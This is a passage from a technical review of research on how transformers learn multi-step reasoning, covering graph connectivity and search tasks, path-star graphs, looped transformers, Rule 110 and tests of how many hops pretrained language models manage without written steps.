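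The models also failed on a graph made of two separate groups of ten nodes, where every node links to all the others in its group. Every connected pair in this graph is directly linked, so a model that copied its input would have been right.

The cause, according to Ye and colleagues, is a heuristic based on counting links. The correct answer does not depend on how the nodes are numbered, and in the simplified model, training produces weights that respect this symmetry. They prove that such weights can have only two components. One is built from the identity matrix I, compares two nodes' rows entry by entry, and yields the powers of A. The other is built from J, the matrix of all ones, and ignores which entries match. Applied to A, it gives

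A J A = d dᵀ

where *d* lists each node's degree, the number of links it has (including the one to itself). The score for nodes *i* and *j* is simply dᵢ × dⱼ. In the random graphs, nodes have about 1.5 links to others on average, and the well-connected ones tend to belong to the same large group, so a high product is a good sign that a path exists. In the two-chain graphs, any two nodes that aren't at the end of a chain score 3 × 3 = 9, whether or not they are on the same chain.

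Training graphs beyond the model's reach strengthen this heuristic. Suppose a two-layer model is given two connected nodes that are twelve links apart. The I component gives this pair a score of zero whatever its weights are, so only the J component can reduce the error. Unconnected pairs weaken the heuristic, because the J component wrongly connects them. Ye and colleagues prove that the J component shrinks to zero if graphs within reach dominate the training data, and grows if enough connected graphs are beyond reach. In a one-layer model, both components grew for roughly the first 200 of 10,000 training steps, while there were still easy pairs to learn. After that, the data strengthened one component over the other.

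The remedy is to remove training graphs whose diameter is more than the model can cover. When Ye and colleagues trained the two-layer standard transformer only on graphs with a diameter of at most nine, it generalised to the two chains and did better on the two densely linked groups. A few larger graphs did no harm in the simplified model. Removing too many graphs did cause harm, because a one-layer model, which can cover three links, failed on test chains of length three when its training graphs had diameters of at most two.

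This theory doesn't explain all the failures. Adding layers did not help the original models generalise, even though three layers can cover 27 links and nodes in the 20-node training graphs are at most 19 links apart. Ye and colleagues argue that models also need training graphs with distances close to the maximum they can cover, which small random graphs can't provide for a deeper model. That might explain failures on long chains, but it hardly explains those on the densely linked groups, where every path has a single link. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) tries another way to add depth on the same task, running the same layers more times at test than in training.

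### Training data without cues

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, also found that the choice of training graphs determines what a transformer learns. In their task, the model receives a graph of one-way links without cycles, a start node and a goal that is always reachable, and must give the next node on a path to the goal. One example has the links 4→1, 8→3, 3→6, 8→4 and 2→3, with start 8 and goal 6. The model has to choose between 3 and 4, and the correct answer is 3 because 3 links to 6.

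They measure difficulty by lookahead, the number of links a model must search before it can be sure of the next step. The model can stop once it has reached the goal or searched every wrong branch to its end, so the lookahead is the length of the correct path or of the longest wrong branch, whichever is shorter. In the example, both lengths are two.

Random graphs make poor training data for this task because most have a lookahead of only one or two, and larger values are exponentially rarer. They also contain cues, such as a randomly placed goal being more likely to lie on a branch with more nodes. Saparov and colleagues therefore designed a "balanced" set of graphs in which every lookahead is equally common and such cues don't help. They trained six-layer transformers on 883 million examples with up to 41 nodes. The models had one attention head per layer, and every position could attend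 to every other. The table shows their accuracy on new graphs.

| Training graphs | Random graphs | Star graphs | Lookahead 4 | Lookahead 5 | Lookahead 12 | Lookahead 16 | Lookahead 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 99% | 81% | 93% | 26% | 40% | 50% | 49% |
| Star-shaped | 65% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Balanced | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Balanced, lookahead up to 12 | 99% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 49% |

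The model trained on random graphs scores 99% on new random graphs but fails when it must search five or more links ahead. At the longest lookaheads it scores near 50%, which is no better than guessing because a 41-node graph has room for only two branches of length 20. The model trained on lookaheads up to 12 remains accurate at 13 and 14, but its accuracy drops beyond that.

### Merging sets of reachable nodes

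To find out how the successful models search, Saparov and colleagues reconstructed the computation for individual examples. They changed one attention weight at a time to see which affected the answer, and altered the names and positions in the input to find what information each important attention operation relied on. They then kept only the operations they could trace from the input to the output.

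They call the resulting algorithm path merging. Each node's position stores a set of nodes that it can reach. In each layer, the position attends to a node at the edge of its set and adds that node's set to its own. If node 1's set contains 3, and node 3's set contains 5, then node 1 can add 5 to its set. All the nodes do this in parallel, and the distance covered can double in every layer. The algorithm can also work backwards, with each set containing the nodes that can reach a given node.

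In the model trained on balanced graphs, the analysis found an unbroken series of merges for every node on the correct path in 92% to 99% of examples, depending on the lookahead. In an untrained model, it found this in at most 5% of examples. But it also found this in 88% of the lookahead-5 examples for the model trained on random graphs, which answered only 26% of such questions correctly. Finding these merges is therefore good evidence that information about the path reaches the final position, but much weaker evidence that the model uses it to choose the right branch.

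The models also merged sets less efficiently than they could have. In the balanced model, only about 70% to 85% of merges joined the largest sets available at that layer. Six layers of full doubling would cover 64 links, far more than the 20 that any graph required, so training did not require more efficient merging. Saparov and colleagues use this inefficiency to explain why the model trained on lookaheads up to 12 failed on lookaheads slightly above 12.

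### Larger graphs, larger models and written steps

Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models on 236 million balanced examples, with 14 random starting points for each maximum graph size. As that size rose from 8 towards 50 nodes, the share of runs that learned the training task fell almost to zero. Depth was not the obstacle, since eight layers would cover 256 links if each layer doubled the distance covered. Too little training may have been part of the reason, because the six-layer model that succeeded on graphs of up to 41 nodes had seen almost four times as many examples.

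Making the models wider, from 0.9 million to 60 million parameters, had no clear effect on how much training they needed on graphs of up to 31 nodes. Saparov and colleagues conclude that scale is unlikely to produce robust search. They allow that it might in much larger models, and current language models are far larger than the largest one they tested.

They also let models write out the search. In one version, the model performed a depth-first search, which follows one branch as far as it goes and then backs up to the last node with an unexplored branch. Given the graph and the nodes visited so far, the model predicted the next node to visit. In another version, it alternated between choosing a visited node with an unvisited neighbour and naming that neighbour. Written steps reduced the number of layers required, and a three-layer model learned the depth-first version at every graph size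 tested. But larger graphs still took more training, and larger models used more computation to learn the task, even though they needed fewer examples. These results support the conclusion that written steps make search learnable with few layers but don't stop the training required from growing. The paper draws a stronger conclusion, that written steps fail to solve the problem.

### Star graphs and the training signal

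*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduced the path-star task, which standard language-model training fails to teach even on tiny graphs. Each graph has a start node with several arms of equal length leading out from it. The prompt lists all the links, usually in shuffled order, and names the start node and a target, which is the node at the end of one arm. The model must write out that arm from start to target. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) gives an example in which the start is 29, the target is 2, and the answer is 29, 12, 6, 59, 2.

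Only the step from 29 to 12 requires a choice. A model could make it easily by tracing the arm back from 2 through 59 and 6 to 12, because each node on an arm has only one link leading to it. Yet transformers and Mamba chose the right arm no more often than chance, even when the test graphs were the same size as those in training.

The problem lies in how the model learns. During training, it predicts each node given the correct earlier nodes. Given 12, it can find the next node by looking up the single link 12→6, and it can predict the rest of the arm the same way. Only the first prediction benefits from tracing the whole arm. The model quickly learns the single lookup but never learns to get the first step right. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) argues that once the model has learned the lookup, learning the first step is at least as hard as learning parity. *Deep sequence models tend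 to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) points out that a transformer can learn the task after a simple change that makes it predict several tokens at once, so the architecture is not the cause of the failure.

Frydenlund shows that even ordinary next-token training can succeed after small changes to the task. With eight-layer transformers and 100 million training examples, the original version was unlearnable on graphs of only nine nodes. It became learnable, at least on small graphs, after any of these changes:

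- hiding or replacing some of the earlier nodes of the answer during training
- naming a random node on the arm as the target, instead of always the last one
- mixing arms of different lengths
- training on certain branching trees and then testing on stars

The model can still use the single lookup after the second and third changes, so that lookup can't be the whole cause of the failure. Frydenlund argues that all the changes work because they give the model easier versions of the same problem, such as tracing an arm back by two links before tracing it back by four. Training on shorter chains helped with k-fold composition for a similar reason.

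The hard part may be following the links along an arm rather than choosing between arms. In another experiment, Frydenlund had models first list the two ends of every arm, which doesn't require choosing an arm. Only 4 of 80 runs learned the task. The models could name the nodes next to the start and put them in order, but they couldn't follow the chain of links from each node to match it to the other end of its arm.

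In tests with up to five arms of up to 15 nodes, none of these changes kept working as the arms became longer or more numerous. A different training objective may do better. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) trained eight-layer transformers to predict both the next token and how soon each token would appear. On stars with five arms of length five, only this method reached perfect accuracy, and models trained to predict several exact tokens failed.

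These failures seem to contradict the near-perfect scores that Saparov and colleagues report on star graphs. Frydenlund attributes the difference to the mixture of graph shapes and lengths in their training data, which gave the models easier cases to learn from. Their models also had to predict only the next node, so easy predictions didn't dilute the training signal, and the models could attend in both directions. The direction of attention matters because Frydenlund's models learned some of the original tasks when the links of each arm appeared in order, so that every position could attend to the link before its own.

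### Looking ahead during a depth-first search

A model that writes out its search can use additional layers to make fewer wrong turns. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) prove how much each layer can add to a depth-first search on directed graphs.

A two-layer transformer can search a graph without looking ahead. In the first layer, the position holding each link's end node copies the name of the link's start node. In the second, one head gives a high score to every unvisited node that the current node links to, and another gives a lower score to the node the search came from. The model therefore moves to an unvisited node if it can and otherwise backs up. For a graph with *N* nodes, this takes a constant number of heads, vectors of length proportional to *N* and about log *N* bits of precision. With a single layer, the product of the number of heads, width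 and precision must grow in proportion to *N*² on graphs with many links, even to find the only link out of a given node. The proof of this bound adapts the communication argument that rules out induction in a small one-layer network.

With *k* ≥ 3 layers, the model can also check, before each move, whether the target is within

1 + 2^(k−3)

links by way of a particular neighbour. If so, it moves there. Three layers look two links ahead, six look nine ahead and ten look 129 ahead. The construction closely resembles path merging. Each link's position stores the set of nodes reachable from either end, and every layer between the second and the last doubles the distance these sets cover.

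The check gives only a yes or no. If several neighbours pass, the model takes the first in a fixed order, which may not be the closest to the target. If none passes, it searches as it would without looking ahead. Ma and Sojoudi therefore don't claim that the search as a whole becomes exponentially shorter.

They also prove that training can find the two-layer search. Their model starts with a fixed first layer and learns where the second layer attends, training on a single graph shape with the node names shuffled. In the limit of long training, it learns to search every graph with the same number of nodes. In experiments with 16 nodes, it made correct moves on 300 unseen random graphs. It learned last the cases where the current node linked back to the node the search had come from, because both heads then added to the score for going back. The proof doesn't extend to models with three or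 more layers, so whether training would find the doubling look-ahead remains unproven.

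## When trained models do compute in order

Most of the trained transformers that researchers have examined regroup their steps, but some compute them in order. For example, the model that Yao and colleagues trained on stored facts followed those facts one person at a time. Other transformers do the same, or nearly so, usually because researchers designed the training to encourage it or because the network applies the same layers repeatedly.

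### Chains of signed variables

LEGO, short for Learning Equality and Group Operations, is a task that Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, designed to study chains of reasoning. Each input is a shuffled list of assignments, such as

d = −c; b = −a; a = +1; c = +b

The model must report every variable's value, which is always 1 or −1. Working through this chain in order gives a = 1, b = −1, c = −1 and d = 1.

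The counting shortcut for parity also works for the last variable in the chain. That variable is the only one that appears just once, and its value is 1 if the whole list contains an even number of minus signs. Here there are two, so d is 1. The shortcut fails for variables in the middle of the chain, because a model would first have to determine which minus signs come before them.

The main experiments used chains of twelve variables and two twelve-layer models. BERT has different weights in every layer, while ALBERT applies one layer twelve times. When training started from random weights, both models learned the last variable before almost all the others, and accuracy on one of the early variables dropped. Accuracy on the last variable then fell too, before rising again with the rest. Zhang and colleagues infer that the models first counted minus signs, then switched to a method that gets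 every variable right.

Learning to count also made the models worse at extending a chain. Models trained on the first five variables and the last one had more information than models trained on the first five alone, but they did worse on the variables just after the fifth. Models with pretrained weights seemed to skip the counting phase.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the models worked in order by training a probe at each layer to read the variables' values. If a model resolves one variable per layer, each variable becomes readable one layer after the previous variable. ALBERT came closer to this pattern than BERT, although neither matched it exactly. After training on only the first six variables in a chain, ALBERT was nearly perfect on the seventh and eighth, while BERT was only somewhat better than chance on the seventh. ALBERT's result is what one would expect if it had learned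 a single step that it could repeat.

But the same study contains evidence against one step per layer. At that rate, twelve layers could resolve only about twelve variables, yet the models generalised even better to chains of twenty, which were longer than the fourteen-variable chains used in training. In tests with shallower models, the number of layers needed appeared to grow more slowly than the chain. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the models may not be using the step-by-step method. The probes therefore suggest that models with repeated weights are more likely to work in order, but not that any of these models did so strictly.

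Zhang and colleagues also tried a harder version in which elements of S3 replace the signs, so the order of the operations matters. Models with random initial weights had trouble learning even the training examples, and no model could extend the chain by more than one variable.

### A network trained to take one step per layer

A small single-author experiment from 2026 provides more direct evidence of step-by-step computation. The author wanted to train a transformer to work in order and first tried LEGO's signed variables, but the model counted the minus signs instead. The author then switched to products of up to six symmetries of a triangle (the group S3).

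Multiplying from left to right requires only the group's 36-entry multiplication table. The author's rival hypothesis was that the model used a single lookup table with an entry for each of the 6⁶ = 46,656 possible sequences of six elements. An associative scan is a third possibility.

The main model had eight layers and vectors of length 96. At first, the training loss covered only the final answer, which left the other positions free to hold intermediate results. Once the model reached 100% accuracy, training continued with a loss on every token, as in ordinary language modelling. The training data weighted sequences in proportion to the square of their length.

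The logit lens showed the six results appearing in layers 1, 1, 3, 4, 4 and 5. They appear in the right order, but the model merged some of the steps. The fourth and fifth results first appear in the same layer, so the fifth can't be built from the fourth. The author suspects that the fifth step uses a combined lookup table, which would take the third result and the next two elements and need 216 entries. The second result is also doubtful, because the lens gave it a probability of only 26%, against 17% for a random guess.

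An ablation test checked whether the model used these results. In a step-by-step computation, each intermediate result has a deadline, the last layer where it can appear and still leave enough layers for the remaining steps. Zeroing the vectors at the intermediate positions after their deadlines left accuracy near 100%, but zeroing them at the deadline destroyed it. In one case, the model partly recovered and seemed to use a different method for one of the later steps.

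In a second model, trained with a loss on every token from the start, the intermediate results never became readable, and removing the vectors at the deadlines did no harm. The answer began to appear by layer 3, too early for the model to have taken six steps in a row. The author concludes that the model had memorised the large table, but a scan would explain the early answer equally well, because it takes only three rounds for six elements. Li and colleagues found scan-like methods in models trained on the same group.

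Whether the recipe produced a sequential model also depended on the random seed, so the author had to inspect each model. Models that shared weights between layers learned the sequential method more easily, but only when training scored the final answer alone. The study shows that training can produce a mostly sequential transformer on a tiny problem, and suggests that this takes considerable effort.

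### Longer reads in deeper layers

Some language models follow a chain in order but cover more steps at a time as they go. In *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*, Jin, Deng and Wang (2026) tested models on short programs such as "K = apple, B = K, D = B", followed by an instruction to print D. The programs usually mixed lines from two or three chains. Pretrained models could reliably follow only about two lines.

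Jin and colleagues then added a small trainable component, called a LoRA, to one layer of Qwen3-8B, a model with 36 layers. It replaces each token's vector *h* with

s·h + BAh

where *s* is a number close to 1 and BA is a matrix of rank eight. This adds 65,537 parameters and leaves all the original ones unchanged. Accuracy on chains of 24 lines rose from 15.5% to 99%. The LoRA works on each token separately, so only the model's original attention heads can carry information from one line to another.

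The table shows how this happens on chains of sixteen lines. A line counts as resolved when a probe at that line can identify the starting word the line leads back to.

| | Layer 16 | Layer 17 | Layer 18 | Layer 19 | Layer 20 | Layer 21 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines resolved so far | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 16 |
| How many lines up attention reaches | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |

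Going from five lines to sixteen takes six layers. It would take eleven if the model resolved one line per layer, and two if the model doubled its reach with each layer. No layer advances by more lines than its attention reaches. Jin and colleagues distinguish this from pointer doubling because the attention spreads over several earlier lines instead of making separate jumps that double in length.

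The growth is probably gradual because the model can look up an earlier line only once that line's name is available at the current line. At first, each line holds only the name on its right-hand side, so the model can look up only the line's parent, which is the line that defines that name. Attention to the parent brings in the names of lines further up, and later layers use these names to read from more distant lines. Probes could recover the names of earlier lines at lines the model had not yet resolved, which supports this account.

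Jin and colleagues tested how long reads affect Ouro-1.4B, a language model that applies its 24 layers four times. After fine-tuning with a LoRA, attention reached one, two, four and five lines up in the four loops, respectively. When they blocked the long reads by stopping program lines from attending more than one line up, the longest chain the model could follow after three loops fell from 17.8 lines to 9.4. Blocking attention to the parent line instead stopped progress along the chain. The long reads therefore speed up the computation, but it depends on the single links between each line and its parent. With only those links, each layer can pass information at most one line down the chain, so the model still computes in order, but more slowly.

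In Qwen3-8B, blocking attention to parent lines in layers 14 to 22 reduced accuracy on two chains of six, eight or twelve lines to about 50%, which is chance level. Blocking it in layers 23 to 29 left accuracy at 98% or higher, because by then the model had already resolved the lines.

Small looped transformers that Jin and colleagues trained from scratch on these programs followed a similar pattern. In 108 of 165 layer-by-layer steps, the model advanced exactly as far as its attention reached. It advanced less far in 49 steps and further in eight. The lengthening reads therefore also occur in models trained from scratch, not only in a pretrained model with a LoRA.

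### Loops are not layers

Looped transformers can seem to use a shortcut when they do not, because one loop may contain many layers. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, studied two models that Kohli and colleagues had trained on chains of stored facts. Each model repeats a block of four layers. One was trained with six loops and the other with a varying number. The table shows when each first reached 80% accuracy.

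| Training | Hops | Loops needed | Layers applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six loops | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Six loops | 12 | 6 | 24 |
| Varying number of loops | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Varying number of loops | 12 | 5 | 20 |

The models always need fewer loops than hops but more layers than hops, so they could be following one link at a time.

Probes could decode the intermediate entities in chain order over successive loops. To test whether the model used these entities, Massoli and colleagues took ten-hop questions and, at one position, replaced only the part of the vector that encoded the current entity. The replacement came from a question with a different starting entity but the same remaining relations. After one more loop, the next two entities had changed to match the replacement in 81% to 98% of cases. The third had changed in 31% to 71% of cases, and the fourth was almost unaffected.

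One pass through four layers thus carries a change about two or three hops down the chain. If the model had already combined all the remaining relations, it could have gone directly to the new answer, but after replacements in the first four loops, that answer almost never appeared before loop five. When the replacement came from a question that reached the same entity by different relations, the model kept its original answer more than 99% of the time. The replaced part of the vector therefore seems to represent the entity regardless of how the model reached it.

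In Jin and colleagues' programs, Ouro-1.4B with a LoRA trained on longer programs followed 60 lines in four loops, or fifteen lines per loop. Nearly all the progress took place in nine of the 24 layers in each loop, so the model covered more than one line per working layer (60 lines in 36 layers). The line count alone would not require a shortcut, because the four loops contain 96 layers in total.

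### How far extra loops can go

A network that has learned one reusable step should be able to solve longer problems by running more loops. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PAR*, trained a model explicitly to do this. They made the middle eight layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a 24-layer language model, repeatable. The model had to track five items in five boxes through a series of swaps, which amounts to multiplying elements of S5. After loop *k*, it had to report the state after the first *k* swaps.

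After training on at most 32 swaps, the looped model was right about all five boxes in 95.5% of sequences with 512 swaps. The same language model writing out every state was right in only 0.8% of them. The looped model's success at that length is a clear case of computing in order, but it takes many steps. The model applies eight layers per swap, or 4,096 for the whole sequence, whereas an associative scan would need nine rounds.

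The training targets were essential. Wang and colleagues compared several methods on a version of the task that asks about only one box, after training on up to sixteen moves. The last column gives the length at which accuracy fell halfway to chance, as a multiple of the training length.

| What the loops must predict | Vectors rescaled after each loop? | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| The current state, at every loop | Yes | At least 16 times |
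| The current state, at every loop | No | 1.8 times |
| The final answer, at every loop | Yes | 2.0 to 2.1 times |
| The final answer, at the last loop only | Yes | Less than 1 to 8 times, depending on the seed |

The rescaling keeps each vector at the size it had after the first loop. Without it, small changes in size build up until the repeated layers no longer work as they did in training.

A working shortcut can also prevent a model from learning the sequential method. On A5, Wang and colleagues started one training run from a model that could already multiply up to sixteen elements in a single pass. That model kept its single-pass solution and solved sequences only up to about 1.4 times the training length, while models that started from the original language model reached sixteen times. The method was less reliable in larger models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The best of three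 runs at each size was perfect at sixteen times the training length, but average accuracy ranged from 58% to 81%.

Giving a model one loop per step does not guarantee that it performs one step in each loop. In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on sequences of two to ten swaps of five coloured balls. They ran one loop per swap but scored only the final arrangement. The best looped model got 99.4% of sequences with 11 to 19 swaps exactly right, 35.1% of those with 20 to 40 and almost none of those with 40 to 80. A larger model with twelve separate layers got 38.1% of the sequences with 11 to 19 swaps right and none of those with 20 to 40.

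Jung and colleagues also varied the number of loops in one of their models. On 20 to 40 swaps, running 25% more loops than swaps raised accuracy from 20.0% to 29.4%, but with three times as many loops as swaps, accuracy was only 24.4%. If each loop performed exactly one swap, the extra loops should not have helped. The researchers suggest that the model instead refines its answer gradually.

On graphs, the number of links covered in one loop depends on the architecture. Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, trained a looped model with a single layer in which each node can attend only to itself and its neighbours. Information can therefore cross only one link per loop, which rules out path merging. Questions about paths of *N* links needed *N* loops, and accuracy fell to chance with one loop fewer. After training on paths of up to five links, the model was perfect on paths of up to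 eight links but no better than chance on paths of ten, even with enough loops. Wider models could solve paths of ten links, so the number of loops alone did not set the limit.

Chen's experiment shows how the wrong training target encourages guessing. When training also scored the final answer at every loop, the models got 65% to 69% of the twelve-link questions right after a single loop. One loop can reach only nodes one link away, so the models must have used some statistical cue. These models failed on paths of ten links. Wang and colleagues had little success on reachability either, and every method they tried stayed below 3.5 times the training length. They argue that a search spreads to many nodes at once, so there is no single intermediate state for each loop to predict.

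Without a restriction to neighbours, one loop can triple the distance covered. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* proves that a simplified model of this kind learns to compute

Hₜ = E + γ^((3ᵗ − 1)/2) · (P^(3ᵗ) − E)

after *t* loops. P is a matrix that spreads information between neighbouring nodes, every entry of E is 1/N for a graph of N nodes, and γ is a number that training determines. The power 3ᵗ is the useful part, because it spreads information further along real paths. But γ is usually slightly below 1, so the part of the output that depends on the graph fades with each loop. If γ is 0.999, the factor in front of that part is 0.99 after three loops, 0.69 after six and 0.04 after eight. The output then approaches E, which treats all pairs of nodes alike, and the model reports connections that don't exist.

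Extra loops help only within a limited range. A model trained with three loops on paths of four nodes was exactly right on paths of sixteen nodes when it ran six loops, but not when it ran too few or too many. This model does not compute in order, even though it is looped and solves larger problems with more loops. The looped models trained on k-hop induction also did not need one pass per hop. Repeating layers makes a sequential method easier to learn and reuse, but a looped model can just as well repeat a round of doubling or tripling.

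### Rule 110

All the tasks above have a known parallel shortcut. Rule 110, the cellular automaton with no known general shortcut, is therefore a better test of long serial computation. At each step, every cell looks at its left neighbour, itself and its right neighbour. It becomes 0 if they read 111, 100 or 000, and 1 otherwise. With zeros beyond both ends, a row of five cells develops like this:

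00010 → 00110 → 01110 → 11010

Predicting the state of Rule 110 after a given number of steps is P-complete, which means that any problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time can be efficiently translated into such a prediction. A fast parallel method for Rule 110 would therefore give us one for all those problems, which most theorists think is impossible.

A transformer can still combine a few steps in one layer by brute force. A cell's value after two steps depends on five cells, which have 32 possible patterns, so one layer could look up the result. After ten steps, it depends on 21 cells, which have about two million patterns. Brute force can therefore reduce the number of layers by a modest factor, but it can't keep doubling the number of steps covered with each layer, as pointer doubling does.

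*Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (Lee, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) used Rule 110 to test a four-layer model that combines attention with recurrent layers. The model read four rows of 24 cells each and then had to give the first cell of each row after *t* steps of the rule. It lost access to each row's tokens before reading the next, so it had to do the computation while reading and store the result in its recurrent memory. Accuracy fell rapidly as *t* increased, although the amount of input stayed the same, so the difficulty came from the computation rather than a lack of memory.

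For 32-step problems, Lee and colleagues let the model pass over each row several times before moving on. With a single pass, it reached about 10% exact accuracy after nearly five billion training tokens, which was close to guessing. Two passes raised this to about 20%, and three or four passes to more than 30%. Four passes use only sixteen layers for 32 steps, so the model can't have reached all its correct answers by performing one step per layer. The recurrent layers also compute along the row, which makes it harder to compare this model with an ordinary transformer.

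Unlike pointer chasing, Rule 110 can measure how many steps a model can perform one after another. A model that follows a thousand links with twelve layers may have needed only ten rounds, by repeatedly composing the table of links with itself. A model that predicted Rule 110 a thousand steps ahead on long, unfamiliar rows would need either many successive rounds of computation or a method that nobody knows.

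Rows of 24 cells are too short for this argument to apply fully. They have only about 17 million possible starting states, and five billion training tokens contain roughly 200 million rows, so most test rows probably appeared in training. P-completeness also doesn't rule out a special method that works for one fixed row length. Rows of 100 cells would have about 10³⁰ starting states, far too many for training to cover.

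In the same study, extra passes also helped on Depo, the ring-following task. With one pass, the model made little progress on questions of four or more hops. With two passes, it stalled at eight hops, and it began to improve at sixteen only with four passes. A model can use pointer doubling on Depo, but there is no practical counterpart for Rule 110, so a benefit from more passes doesn't by itself show that a model is computing in order.

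## Step-count tests on pretrained language models

Language models trained on ordinary text can reliably follow only a few dependent steps without writing them down. In tests from October 2026, three large open models followed three links in the prompt at least 94% of the time, but only one did better than chance at six links. Models that write out their steps can follow many more, although they can make a mistake at each one.

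### What changes with a pretrained model

Researchers usually don't know exactly what was in a pretrained model's training data, as they do when they train a model from scratch, so a right answer may not come from following the steps. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Answering takes two lookups, first 1984 and then the United States. But Johansson is American, so a model trained on text that often mentions her near "United States" could answer correctly even if it hadn't learned her birth year. Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore exclude questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in training.

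Invented facts avoid this problem. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and other models fine-tuned on such facts could not combine two of them without writing out the intermediate step, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. Kohli and colleagues' finding that a fact has to be stored in the right layer could explain the difference, if pretraining stores familiar facts in more layers than brief fine-tuning stores invented ones.

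Tokenisation adds work that the step count leaves out. When a name takes up several tokens, as in the Depo2 task, the model has to assemble it before looking it up. *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) avoids this for the answers in its family-relations task by allowing only single-token relations, which rules out "mother-in-law".

The prompt's format can also change the result. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 did better than chance on problems of up to seven steps with worked examples in the prompt, and up to five without them. Curth and colleagues found that Phi-4-Reasoning had the right answer to up to 50% of ten-hop questions in its intermediate layers but gave it only 10% of the time. It often produced a blank to fill in instead, perhaps because the prompt lacked the chat format the model was trained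 on.

Finally, a pretrained model may write out its steps, which changes what the test measures. Writing lets the model carry out more dependent steps than its layers allow in one forward pass, but errors can build up. To measure that single-pass limit, researchers turn off the model's written reasoning and ask for the answer directly.

### How many hops models manage without writing

In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models this way, ranging from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. Some questions chain up to six real facts. For example, "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" chains two. They dropped chains with a direct link between items that weren't neighbours in the chain, and tested each model's memory only on chains whose individual facts it could recall. In another version, the prompt gave the facts under invented names, along with 16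 decoy chains that used the same relations.

The detailed results are for DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron. With the facts in the prompt, all three answered every two-hop question correctly. Kimi's accuracy fell from 99% at three hops to 81% at four, 58% at five and 29% at six, while DeepSeek fell to chance by five hops and Nemotron by six. From memory, the three models correctly answered only 37% to 64% of two-hop questions and at most 12% of those with four or more hops. They did best when the prompt gave the facts under their real names, which let them use both the prompt and their memory. Their accuracy at six hops was then 36% to 71%.

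The same models did far worse on graphs. Detkov and colleagues listed the links of a random graph with 50 to 60 nodes and about three links per node, then asked for a node exactly *k* links from a starting node. The three models named a direct neighbour correctly 99% to 100% of the time, but a node two links away only 9% to 40% of the time and a node three links away 12% to 24% of the time. By a rough calculation, about 14% of the nodes in such a graph are two links from the start and about 24% are three links away, so at three links the models did no better than random guessing.

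A shortage of layers can't explain the failure at two hops, because these models followed two links perfectly when each item had only one successor. In the graph task, a node has several neighbours, and the model also has to rule out nodes with a shorter path to the start. The amount of work per hop therefore differs between tasks.

Xu and colleagues used star graphs like those in the path-star task, but asked the model to name only the first node on the arm leading to the target. Their score is 0 for guessing among the arms and 1 for perfect accuracy. The table shows the range of GPT-5.4's scores on graphs with two to ten arms.

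| Nodes per arm | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples in the prompt | 0.90–1.00 | 0.78–0.88 | 0.28–0.54 | 0.10–0.23 |
| Examples in the prompt | 0.98–1.00 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.70–0.92 | 0.36–0.76 |

GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, was thus reliable up to four steps. The headline figure of seven means only that it did detectably better than chance at that length for at least one number of arms. The nominal step count is also one too high, since tracing a seven-node arm from its end back to its first node takes six lookups.

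Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned models on graphs of a single arm length, so that the models had no easier cases to learn from. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B learned to solve graphs with five nodes per arm but not six. Yet models trained on five did better than chance on arms of up to eight nodes, so they had enough layers for problems they couldn't learn from directly. The training sets were small, with 2,000 examples for Qwen3-32B and only 100 for GPT-4o, and the results were erratic. For example, GPT-4o learned the task at five nodes per arm with two, three, five and ten arms, but not with four. Models trained to write out the path backwards from the target solved arms of twenty nodes after only 20 training updates.

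Even two hops through facts in the prompt seem to require a large model. In November 2026, Allen-Zhu reported on models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens of ordinary text. To answer a question about someone's birth year, the models had to follow a link in the prompt and then find the year there. Most scored near the 33% expected from guessing. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, but lost most of this advantage when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text.

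### Guessing among plausible answers

A pretrained model may fail a two-hop test because it uses the wrong method, even though it could learn the right one almost immediately. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with prompts that said A is the father of B and B is the father of C, then asked whose grandfather A is. The models could answer when the prompt described only this family. When it also described a second family, D, E and F, they chose C and F about equally often.

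To study the cause, Guo and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer on prompts with five such chains in mixed order. Over about the first 400 training steps, it learned to guess among the five final items. After about 800 steps, its accuracy rose abruptly to 100%.

While it was guessing, the small model could tell final items from middle ones without following any links. Each middle item appears twice in the prompt, at the end of one link and the start of the next, while a final item appears only at the end of a link. The second layer collects the items that start links and gives them a negative sign. The third layer adds everything up, so the two appearances of each middle item cancel, leaving the five final items with equal scores.

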